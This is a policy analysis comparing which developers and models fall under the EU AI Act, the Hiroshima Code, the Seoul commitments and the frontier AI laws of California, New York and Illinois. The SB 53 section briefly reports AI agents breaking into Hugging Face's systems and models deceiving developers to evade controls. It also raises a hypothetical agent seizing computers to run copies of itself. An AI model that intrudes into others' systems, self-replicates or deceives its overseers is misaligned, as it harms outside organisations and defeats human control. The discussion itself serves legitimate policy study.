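In practice, the Seoul commitments could be more demanding for an open release. Signatories promised not to deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below set thresholds, and publishing the weights is presumably a form of deployment. A company can't count on filters or account bans to reduce the risks once people run the model on their own computers. Meta and Z.ai, which have both published model weights and signed the commitments, would have to allow for this when deciding what to release. But each company sets its own thresholds, so the decision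 is still largely up to the developer.

### Military use and older models

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act still covers a general-purpose model sold to the public even if an army also uses it. The exclusion mentions only AI systems, not general-purpose models, so it is less clear whether the Act covers a model built solely for a defence ministry. Its developer could argue that a model with only excluded uses should also be excluded, or that supplying it under a private military contract does not place it on the market in the ordinary sense.

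The two voluntary texts, the Hiroshima Code and the Seoul Commitments, do not exclude military AI. The G7 invited public bodies to endorse the Hiroshima Code, and that wording could include a defence ministry that develops advanced AI. A Seoul signatory that trained a frontier model for the armed forces would still have to apply its safety framework. It could withhold some details from the public if publishing them would increase risk, but signatories promised to share more with trusted bodies, including their home governments.

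The EU's remaining exclusion is temporary. Models on the market before 2 August 2025, such as Llama 3.1 405B, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Claude 4 Opus had the same deadline before Anthropic retired it.

| Situation on 2 August 2025 | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|
| Model already on the EU market | Comply by 2 August 2027 |
| Systemic-risk model planned or in training for later release | Notify the Commission within two weeks of 2 August 2025 |
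| Model not yet planned | Follow the normal rules from the start |

The Commission doesn't expect providers of the older models to retrain them, or to make them "unlearn" data, if this is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden. These providers also don't have to recover information about training data that no longer exists. But they must disclose and justify such gaps in their copyright policy and their summary of the training content.

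The 2027 deadline covers older models "throughout their entire lifecycle", which includes the provider's later changes. A developer that released a model in June 2025 could improve it greatly with further training, sell the new version in 2026 and argue that it still has until August 2027 to comply. The same broad definition could therefore postpone the duties for a new commercial version, even though it could also bring an unreleased research version under the Act.

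The Hiroshima Code and the Seoul commitments have no transition period for older models. The Seoul signatories had until the AI summit in France in February 2025 to publish their safety frameworks, but the commitments don't exempt models already released.

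## Frontier AI laws and bills that draw a different line

In the Seoul commitments, "frontier" describes how a model compares with the most advanced ones. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws instead define a "frontier model" as one its developer trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. How heavy the developer's duties are depends on its revenue.

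The models that California law counts as frontier are not always the most advanced ones. xAI trained Grok-3 with about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so Grok-3 will remain a frontier model under that law even after better models appear. Anthropic apparently trained most of its 2026 models, including some that led the field, with less than 10^26 FLOP, so they would not qualify.

The number comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which has since been revoked. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) says that no model on the market had reached the number at the time and that there is no strong technical basis for it.

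### California's two tiers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page reproduces its three main definitions:

- A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.
- A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model, or started to, and has used or intends to use that much compute on it.
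- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer, including those below the revenue line, must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to the National Law Review. Only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, a limit that legislators added while the bill was in progress, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

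| Duty under SB 53 | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report on each new frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | No | Yes |

Because the revenue test includes affiliates, an AI laboratory that earns little itself can still be a large frontier developer if its corporate group earns enough. Coverage starts when training starts, whether or not the developer ever sells the model, so California's law avoids the EU's difficulties over market placement.

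California's compute total includes the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. Unlike the recital to the EU AI Act, the definition doesn't list generating synthetic data. A model that relies heavily on synthetic data might therefore have a lower total in California than in the EU.

The EU and California also treat modified models differently. Suppose a company takes someone else's model, trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and trains it further with 8 × 10^25 FLOP. In the EU, the company probably becomes the provider of the modified model, because it has used more than a third of the original compute. In California, the modified model is a frontier model, but on the most natural reading the company is not a frontier developer, because it has not used 10^26 operations itself.

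### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as Governor Kathy Hochul originally signed it in December 2025, counted a model as frontier only if it used more than 10^26 operations and its compute cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The Act also covered models distilled from frontier models if the compute cost at least $5 million, so a distilled model could fall within the law with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

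New York's legislators had agreed to revise the Act. In March 2026 their amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the whole article and added a new one. The new version uses California's definition of a frontier model, with no cost condition and no mention of distillation. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment also replaced a compute-based definition of large developers with California's $500 million revenue test.

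CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, suggests why New York removed distillation from its law. Legislators probably had DeepSeek's R1 in mind when they included it, and they may have realised later that developers could make small, powerful models in other ways. But the amended law doesn't cover those other models either, so New York now has no rule for small models.

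The amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only use or host other developers' models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers. A small company that builds an agent on Claude through an API would therefore have no duties under the Act.

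Illinois followed in the summer of 2026 with SB 315. The definitions in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, a version from before final passage, match California's almost word for word. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large frontier developers have another year before they need a safety framework, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Unlike the other two states, Illinois also requires these developers to undergo independent audits. The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

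Other bills combine compute and money differently.

| Law or bill | Compute test | Money test |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Above 10^26, or at least 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuned models | Compute cost of at least $100 million, or $10 million for fine-tuned models |
| New York RAISE Act, as signed | Above 10^26; no separate minimum for distilled models | Compute cost above $100 million, or at least $5 million for distilled models |
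| California SB 53, amended RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties only |
| Michigan HB 4668 (bill) | None | More than $5 million of compute on the model and more than $100 million on all the developer's models in 12 months |

SB 53 uses $500 million in revenue only to separate its two tiers, although CSIS treats it as a condition for any coverage. A well-funded start-up that trains a frontier model could therefore have to produce a transparency report for California before it has any revenue.

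### Why SB 53 did not reach the Hugging Face incident

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). One of the models was unreleased, but that did not necessarily exclude the incident, because SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to include risk from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model (California Legislature, *California SB 53*, 2025).

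The main obstacle was that breaking into one company's computers does far less harm than a "critical safety incident" under SB 53. Such an incident generally requires someone's death or injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

SB 53 requires developers to report one kind of incident even if it causes no injury or damage. They must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face agent attacked an outside company, so OpenAI would have had to report it on this ground only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI.

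SB 53's reporting requirement also covers only incidents involving frontier models, and OpenAI does not appear to have published the training compute of either model. If both used less than 10^26 FLOP, the law would not have required a report even if the damage had been far worse.

In August, OpenAI asked California to change SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. It proposed defining these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition covers a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but it might not cover an agent that took over another company's computers to run copies of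 itself and ignored the data on them.

Constantin described OpenAI as the first major AI laboratory to ask for changes to SB 53. OpenAI asked to change when the duties apply and what counts as an incident, but not the 10^26 compute threshold.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, argued that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed the earlier bill, as Pho reported. SB 1047 covered a wider set of harms than SB 53, with a damage threshold of $500 million and a category for grave harm to public safety. The incident might have fallen under that category, but would hardly have met the damage threshold. SB 1047 used the same compute test for new models as SB 53, but its cost condition made it narrower.

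Newsom responded on 18 September with the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). He asked officials for recommendations on, among other things, widening the definition of critical safety incidents to include the recent cases in which developers lost control of their models.

### California's review of its definitions

The California Department of Technology must review the three definitions every year and recommend any changes to the Legislature. It accepted public comments until 1 June 2026, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027. The department has not published a conclusion. In August 2026, the State of California's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no report as filed.

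The review is separate from the report that Newsom's executive order produced in November. In that report, officials recommended more incident reporting, independent testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They also recommended baseline standards for "all AI companies". Taken literally, that would remove both the compute and revenue thresholds. But Newsom had asked specifically about frontier models and frontier developers, so the officials may well have meant only the companies SB 53 already covers.

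In reviewing the definitions, the department must take several things into account:

- similar thresholds in international standards and federal law
- comments from academics, companies, the open-source community and governments
- whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will cover it
- how simple the test is to apply
- whether outsiders can check the result

These considerations conflict. Training compute is a fairly simple measure that developers can estimate early, but outsiders can rarely check it. Anyone with access to a model could check the results of a capability test, but nobody can run the test before the model is trained. A company knows last year's revenue before training begins and often has to publish audited accounts that outsiders can check, but revenue doesn't measure what a model can do.

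The department's task is to keep the definition applying to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", and Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models makes that harder with the present threshold of 10^26 FLOP. If Anthropic trained even one model above that threshold, it is a large frontier developer and has to publish a safety framework. But California's SB 53 requires transparency reports only on its frontier models, so Anthropic could release a Claude model that led every ranking and not have to publish a report on it, provided the model was trained below the threshold.

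Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would match the EU's figure and cover most of the leading models. It would also cover many older or weaker models, although small developers would have only the lighter duties.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that only the Legislature can change the definitions, whatever the department recommends. Earlier drafts would have let the state's attorney general change them by regulation, much as the European Commission can amend the EU's threshold. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), still lists which companies the policy should apply to among the choices California must make as it implements SB 53.

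The Center for Data Innovation prefers a federal definition based on capabilities, which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would develop and regularly update. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, instead adopts the states' definition.

### Anthropic's proposed scope

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published its own proposal for legislation, written mainly for the US federal government. It would apply to a developer that meets two conditions. The developer must make AI models that require more than 10^25 FLOP to train, and it must either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development:

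C > 10^25 and (R > $500 million or S > $1 billion)

where C is training compute in FLOP, R is annual revenue from AI and S is annual spending on AI research and development. The revenue figure would rise with inflation, and a government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic also expects that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that legislators might later add a threshold based on capabilities.

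Some hypothetical developers show how this differs from the existing rules. The EU column assumes that the model is general-purpose, that the developer sells it in the EU and that the Commission has not accepted an argument for excluding it.

| Developer | EU upper tier | SB 53 | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 FLOP; $2 billion in AI revenue | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 × 10^25 FLOP; $50 million in revenue, $100 million on AI research | Yes | No | No |
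| 2 × 10^26 FLOP; $50 million in revenue, $100 million on AI research | Yes | Lighter duties | No |
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP; almost no revenue, $2 billion on AI research | Yes | Lighter duties | Yes |
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP; $20 billion in revenue, of which $100 million from AI; $400 million on AI research | Yes | All duties | No |
| 9 × 10^24 FLOP; $2 billion in AI revenue | Only by designation | No | No |

Unlike the EU rule, the proposal would not cover small developers whose models pass 10^25 FLOP. It also has no equivalent of the EU's designation power, so an agency could not add a dangerous model that fell below the threshold. But it would cover some large developers that the EU rule may not, because it applies to companies that develop models, whether or not they sell them. For example, a company that spent $2 billion a year on research and used its best model only internally would have to comply.

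The proposal would also cover specialised models, because Anthropic refers to "AI models" without requiring them to be general-purpose. For example, it would cover a successor to the genome model Evo 2 if a large company trained it with more than 10^25 FLOP, while the EU's upper tier would probably exclude that model.

Compared with SB 53, Anthropic's proposal would mainly add large developers whose models used between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic's own 2026 models fall in this range, so the proposal would cover more of the company's products than SB 53 does. Well-funded start-ups with little revenue would also move from the lighter duties to the full set.

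The proposal excludes two kinds of developer that SB 53 covers. One is a small company that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP. On Heim and Koessler's optimistic assumptions, such a training run might now cost about $26 million, so the company could stay far below both of Anthropic's financial limits. The other is a large company whose main business isn't AI, such as a bank or carmaker, because Anthropic counts only revenue from AI while California counts all revenue. Anthropic's scope provisions also don't mention affiliates, so a corporate group might stay below the limits by dividing its AI business among several companies.

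The definition of a critical safety incident that Anthropic published a month before the Hugging Face incident would probably not have covered it. Like California's, the definition mostly requires physical injury or catastrophic harm. It adds the theft of a model's parameters, whether or not anyone is hurt, but the Hugging Face agent had not stolen any.

### Sacks's objection

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, criticised a threshold of 10^25 FLOP on 30 November 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had appealed for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he objected that the figure was about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models. He argued that a threshold this low would impose costs on smaller developers that richer companies could absorb more easily.

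A model trained with 10^27 FLOP exceeds 10^25 FLOP by a factor of 100, but most of Anthropic's 2026 models were apparently trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, so a threshold near 10^27 would not cover them.

The argument about small firms does not apply to the June proposal, which would cover only developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. A company just above either threshold would be small only compared with companies such as OpenAI and Google. A developer with $50 million in revenue and a $100 million research budget would have no duties, however much compute it used.

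However, Sacks was responding to Amodei's November appeal, not directly to the June text. His objection would be a good one if Congress adopted the 10^25 figure without the financial conditions. It also applies to the EU AI Act, under which a small company takes on the upper tier's duties as soon as its model passes 10^25 FLOP, unless it persuades the Commission otherwise.

Even with the conditions, medium-sized companies would still face some of the problem. A developer whose AI revenue grew from $490 million to $510 million would have to start paying for outside evaluators, regular risk reports and a security programme. These costs are not much lower for a smaller company, so they would take a larger share of its revenue than of OpenAI's. Legislators could phase the duties in, as Illinois has done, although it gives new large developers only 90 days before the audit requirement starts.

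### Regulating companies instead of models

Anthropic's proposal and SB 53 both combine a test of the model with a test of the company. Legislators could drop the model test and regulate any company that does enough AI development. A measure proposed for the California ballot came close to this. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Fiscal Impact Estimate Report* (2026), it would have created a state commission to regulate "frontier AI companies", defined by their scale and by substantial AI research and development in California.

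One reason for this approach is that much of the danger comes from how a company works. The same security team protects all of its models from theft, and the same managers decide whether staff may use an unreleased model to write training code. A rule for companies could cover all of this at once. Regulators would also not have to decide whether an internal research model is a version of a commercial one, a difficult question under the EU AI Act.

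Company size may also remain a useful measure for longer than compute, because developers keep needing less compute to reach a given capability. A test of total spending would have identified Anthropic as a leading developer in 2026 without estimates of the compute used for each of its models.

In 2025, the Institute for Law & AI favored compute thresholds, combined with other measures, over thresholds based on the developer. It argued that a threshold should be clear, measurable and verifiable, and should correlate with the risk or benefit that a policy addresses. It concluded that compute met those criteria best, though imperfectly. The argument was stronger on risk than on verification, because regulators still depend largely on the compute figures that developers report.

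The serious weakness of regulating only large companies is that a small developer can make a dangerous model. Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, as quoted by CSIS: "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the models the bill targeted. A year later he signed SB 53, which excludes small models and imposes lighter duties on small companies. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 also mentions potential future risks from smaller systems and recommends further legislation.

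An earlier draft of SB 53 had a partial remedy. It would have required the attorney general to send the Legislature a proposal if he found that developers with fewer resources, or well behind the frontier, could create substantial catastrophic risk. He could not have added those developers to the law himself. The final law omits this requirement. The EU's power of designation is quicker than the draft's process would have been, but it covers only general-purpose models.

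How much the gap matters depends on how far behind the small developers are. OpenAI and Anthropic built all the top-scoring models of early September 2026, so a company-size test would have covered those models. It would work less well for abilities that are already dangerous in models several months behind the frontier, such as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox. A sensible law could use company size to decide who has to publish frameworks and hire auditors every year, and let a regulator add a smaller developer when tests show that its model is dangerous. None of the three state laws gives a regulator that power.

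### Agreement on duties, disagreement on coverage

CSIS compared nine sets of rules and proposals as they stood in June 2026: six American state laws and bills, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, the Seoul commitments and an earlier proposal from Anthropic. It did not include the Hiroshima Code. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce their models' risks.

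The nine differ on whom and what they cover. SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose duties only on model developers, for example, while SB 1047 would also have imposed them on companies that rent out large computing clusters. The EU's thresholds are lower than those in the state laws, and CSIS concluded that the EU covers more models, more kinds of risk and a wider set of harms than any of the states.

Its figures for the difference are less reliable. Using Epoch AI's data from May 2026, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. But Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above 10^25 almost a year earlier, so the CSIS total of about eighteen is certainly too low for the EU's threshold. The count of three may also be too low, since many developers keep their training compute secret.

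CSIS attributes the agreement on duties to the many companies, experts and campaign groups that helped draft both the EU's code and the state bills, often at about the same time. The duties are also close to what leading developers were already doing, so those companies had little reason to resist. Scope is harder to agree on because moving a threshold can bring in a company that had no duties before.

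Developers can use much of the same safety framework in the EU and California, but they must work out separately which models and events each law covers. The EU's code requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. California's definition of a critical safety incident has no equivalent category, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face can be reportable in the EU but not in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

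## Which developers are covered once, several times or not at all

Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are the six organisations that have reported under the Hiroshima Code, signed the Seoul commitments and signed the EU's code of practice. Several developers of strong models, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China, have done none of the three. But a developer can have duties under the EU AI Act without having agreed to any rules.

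### How a developer comes under each instrument

The G7 addressed the Hiroshima Code to every organisation that develops advanced AI systems, so in a weak sense it covers DeepSeek as much as OpenAI. But applying the Code and reporting on it are voluntary. According to the UK government (2024), the OECD's reporting system tracks organisations that have chosen to implement the Code. A published report is therefore the best public evidence that a developer has accepted it.

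A promise to report is weaker evidence. Amazon had promised to report by the time the OECD launched the system in February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*, but the OECD did not publish a report from Amazon until 31 October, more than six months after the first round closed. Mistral AI, the leading French developer, was among more than 50 organisations that had pledged by May 2026 to use the new form, but the OECD had published nothing from Mistral by the end of November.

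Some organisations support the Hiroshima process without submitting a report. The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Hiroshima AI Process* lists IBM and Adobe as members of the Partners' Community, a group of organisations that back the process, but neither has submitted one.

The Seoul commitments cover the companies that have agreed to them. The UK government named the first 16 on 21 May 2024. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* counts nine of them as American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The other seven were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, the Technology Innovation Institute and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) from China. MLex (2025) reported that four more joined in February 2025: the chipmaker NVIDIA, the coding company Magic, and two Chinese developers,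 MiniMax and 01.ai. The total was still 20 in December 2025.

The EU AI Act binds developers whether or not they agree to it. Euractiv reported that in August 2026 the AI Office asked more than 30 AI companies how they were complying with the EU's copyright rules. The EU's code of practice had 22 signatories in September, so at least nine of those companies had apparently not signed it.

### What signing the code of practice changes

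Signing the code of practice does not affect whether the AI Act covers a provider, because the code is only a way to show compliance. The European Commission says the code "does not impose obligations" and explains who is in scope in separate guidelines. When the first 26 companies signed in August 2025, Kroet (2025) reported that they would still have to comply with the Act.

A company that has no general-purpose model yet can sign the code if it might provide one in future. A provider that has no systemic-risk model and no plans for one can voluntarily sign the safety chapter if it specifies which of its models it will apply the chapter to. A signature therefore does not prove that a company has a systemic-risk model. Any signatory can withdraw at any time, but withdrawing does not change whether a model is classed as systemic-risk.

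The European Commission treats providers that sign the code more favourably, concentrating on checking whether they follow it. Other providers must tell the AI Office what they have done instead and explain why it is enough, for example by comparing their measures with those in the code. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Signatories could also expect smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

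The advantages of signing are large enough that the code may feel less voluntary than it is. Bertuzzi reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. According to Mätzler, when the AI Office sent its first formal requests in August 2026, it expected providers to have either signed the code or found another way to comply with its three chapters. That comes close to treating the code as the standard for everyone, but providers can still meet it without signing.

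xAI, which signed only the safety chapter, has to show in some other way that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright.

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories. Eight of them had also signed the Seoul commitments: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Cohere and Mistral AI. The other 13 were Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Pleias, LINAGORA, ServiceNow, WRITER, Almawave, Fastweb, Domyn, Dweve, Bria AI, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. Including xAI, which is not a full signatory, the total is 22, four fewer than Kroet reported a year earlier. Some companies may have withdrawn or merged, but the Commission gives no reason on its page.

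### Sixteen organisations compared

The table below combines the OECD's list of Hiroshima reports as of 30 November 2026, the Seoul signatories as of February 2025, and the September 2026 list of code signatories.

The last column is less certain because the Commission has not published its list of systemic-risk models. "Known" means the experts who drafted the EU's safety chapter named one of the developer's models as carrying systemic risk. "Estimated" means Epoch AI put at least one of the developer's models at or above 10^25 FLOP in June 2025. "Unknown" means there is no such evidence either way. The Act covers a model in any group only if the developer has placed it on the EU market.

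| Organisation | Hiroshima reports | Seoul commitments | EU code of practice | EU upper tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025, October 2026 | May 2024 | Signed | Estimated |
| Anthropic | April 2025, October 2026 | May 2024 | Signed | Known |
| Google | April 2025, probably October 2026 | May 2024 | Signed | Estimated |
| Microsoft | April 2025, October 2026 | May 2024 | Signed | Unknown |
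| Amazon | October 2025 | May 2024 | Signed | Unknown |
| Meta | None | May 2024 | Not signed | Estimated |
| xAI | None | May 2024 | Safety chapter only | Estimated |
| Mistral AI | None, but pledged | May 2024 | Signed | Estimated |
| NVIDIA | None | February 2025 | Not signed | Estimated |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | None | May 2024 | Not signed | Estimated, from older models |
| DeepSeek | None | Not signed | Not signed | Unknown |
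| Alibaba | None | Not signed | Not signed | Unknown |
| Moonshot | None | Not signed | Not signed | Unknown |
| Fujitsu | April 2025, October 2026 | Not signed | Not signed | Unknown, but unlikely |
| Salesforce | April 2025, October 2026 | Not signed | Not signed | Unknown, but unlikely |
| Fayston Preparatory School | April 2025, October 2026 | Not signed | Not signed | Almost certainly not |

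Google's second date is uncertain because two American entries on the OECD's list are missing their names. The earlier entry, from April 2025, must be Google's, since the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* names Google among the first 19 reporters. The later one is probably Google's too.

Zhipu's status depends on GLM-4 and GLM-4-Plus, which Epoch AI estimated took 1.2 × 10^25 and 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The base model for the newer GLM-5 took less than 10^25 FLOP. A developer can therefore have older models in the upper tier and a newer, better one outside it.

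Epoch AI's June 2025 list of very large models included models from 12 developers. Nine of them (Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Mistral AI, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI) had signed the Seoul commitments. Five (Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI) are on the September 2026 list for the EU's safety chapter, and three (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) have reported under the Hiroshima Code. Of the voluntary lists, the Seoul one therefore includes the most developers of very large models, although it has gained no signatories since February 2025.

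The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* gives an account more favourable to the EU's code, stating that most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models had signed it. Both counts can be right if the Commission believes that some of the 12 have no such model on the EU market. The Commission also has providers' notifications, which Epoch AI doesn't.

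But those notifications come from the companies. In a 2026 open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society and other campaign groups complained that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The groups want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results.

### Developers under all three

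OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the clearest examples of developers covered by all three instruments. Each has reported under the Hiroshima Code and signed the Seoul commitments, and each very probably has models in the EU AI Act's upper tier.

Microsoft and Amazon are on the same lists, but it is less clear whether either has its own systemic-risk model. Epoch AI reviewed Microsoft's recent models closely and found none at or above 10^25 FLOP. Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models, but OpenAI remains their provider. Microsoft and Amazon both signed the EU's safety chapter, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that they have or expect to have a systemic-risk model.

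Cohere, a Canadian developer, is the sixth organisation that appears on all three lists, and Epoch AI found no Cohere model at or above 10^25 FLOP either. Being on all three lists suggests that a company is willing to take part, but it is poor evidence that the company's models are among the most advanced.

Meta and xAI are close to fully covered. Both signed the Seoul Commitments, and both probably have models in the EU AI Act's upper tier, but neither has reported to the OECD under the Hiroshima Code. The Hiroshima list alone is a poor guide to how regulated a developer is, since it includes a Korean school but not Meta.

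### Developers bound only by EU law

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have made none of the voluntary promises, so the AI Act is the only one of the three instruments that can bind them. It applies to the models they offer in the EU, including those that anyone there can download. DeepSeek-V3 used about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP in pre-training, more than 30 times the Commission's criterion for a general-purpose model, so at least the lower tier's duties should apply. Because DeepSeek released V3 before August 2025, it has until August 2027 to comply.

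The lower tier imposes few requirements on open-source models, so it matters most whether any of these companies has a model in the upper tier, but outsiders mostly cannot tell.

One reason is that these developers use compute sparingly. Epoch AI describes many Chinese and open-model companies as "compute-poor", and found that Anthropic had spent more than ten times as much on compute in one year as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. It also noted that DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. A company with little compute has good reason to train efficiently, which can keep a strong model below 10^25 FLOP.

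The Commission could designate such a model under the existing criteria in Annex XIII, but that does not seem to be a priority. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, February 2026) reported on an internal document in which the Commission had moved the criteria for designating systemic-risk models down its list of work for the year.

Some European developers are also bound only by EU law. Aleph Alpha in Germany and Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, have signed the EU code of practice but not the Seoul commitments, and neither has reported under the Hiroshima code. They differ from DeepSeek mainly in using the EU code to show compliance.

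### Capable developers that neither signed nor reported

Most Chinese developers are absent from the voluntary lists, which matters because their models are good and many people use them. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. At the recent rate of progress, seven months is about 8 points on Epoch AI's index. If Moonshot signed the Seoul commitments, whether they covered its best model would depend on how close to the frontier a model has to be.

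The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and that much of this use is hard to track. It attributed the models' popularity to low cost, near-frontier performance and the freedom to customise them. The committee was making a case against dependence on China and also argued that much of China's progress relied on capabilities extracted from American models. Its finding about use still matters here because the voluntary texts don't apply to a company that modifies or hosts a model unless that company has joined them itself.

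Chinese developers may not be able to report under the Hiroshima Code. According to OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a reporting organisation must be based in an eligible jurisdiction. UDLAP, a Mexican university, describes eligible organisations as coming from "OECD and related countries". Eligibility must extend beyond OECD members, since Infosys of India has reported twice, but it may well exclude China. The Seoul Commitments seem to have no such condition, and three Chinese companies have signed them.

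A few developers of very large models might be outside all three instruments. Epoch AI's June 2025 list includes Doubao-pro from ByteDance, Pangu Ultra from Huawei and Metabrain from Aramco, the Saudi oil company. None of these developers has signed the Seoul Commitments or reported under the Hiroshima Code. If Aramco used Metabrain only for its own business in Saudi Arabia, the model would not be on the EU market. The G7's general appeal to developers would still include Aramco, but nobody would expect a report from it.

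This is the most complete gap in the three instruments. It is easy to overstate, because a model that its developer never offers in the EU can do less harm there. But if a model's misuse or escape has effects across borders, keeping it off the EU market does not prevent them.

### Hiroshima reporters with no model near the frontier

By the end of November 2026, the OECD had published 60 reports from about 44 organisations. Of these, only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI appear as developers on Epoch AI's list of models at or above 10^25 FLOP. The others include the Paris public transport operator RATP, the advertising company Criteo, the legal research service Jus Mundi and the freelancer marketplace Malt.

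Leading developers make up a falling share of the organisations that report. The first 19, whose reports were published in April 2025, were mostly AI developers and large Japanese and American technology companies. Another 19 reported for the first time in October and November 2026, after the OECD launched the new form in Paris during France's presidency of the G7. Ten of these were French, but Mistral AI, the only French company with models on Epoch AI's list, was not one of them.

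Fayston Preparatory School, in Korea, was in the first group to report and did so again in 2026. It can report because the OECD asks very little about what an organisation has built. OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* invites reports from developers, deployers and providers of advanced AI systems, so a school that uses such systems in teaching could qualify as a deployer. The new form includes questions for deployers, which makes it easier for a school to report.

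In April 2025, the form did not yet have those questions, but the school could still take part. Under the pilot's rules, OECD staff check only that an organisation is in an eligible place, has answered every question and has provided working links. So nobody had to decide whether the school had developed an advanced AI system, let alone one of the most advanced.

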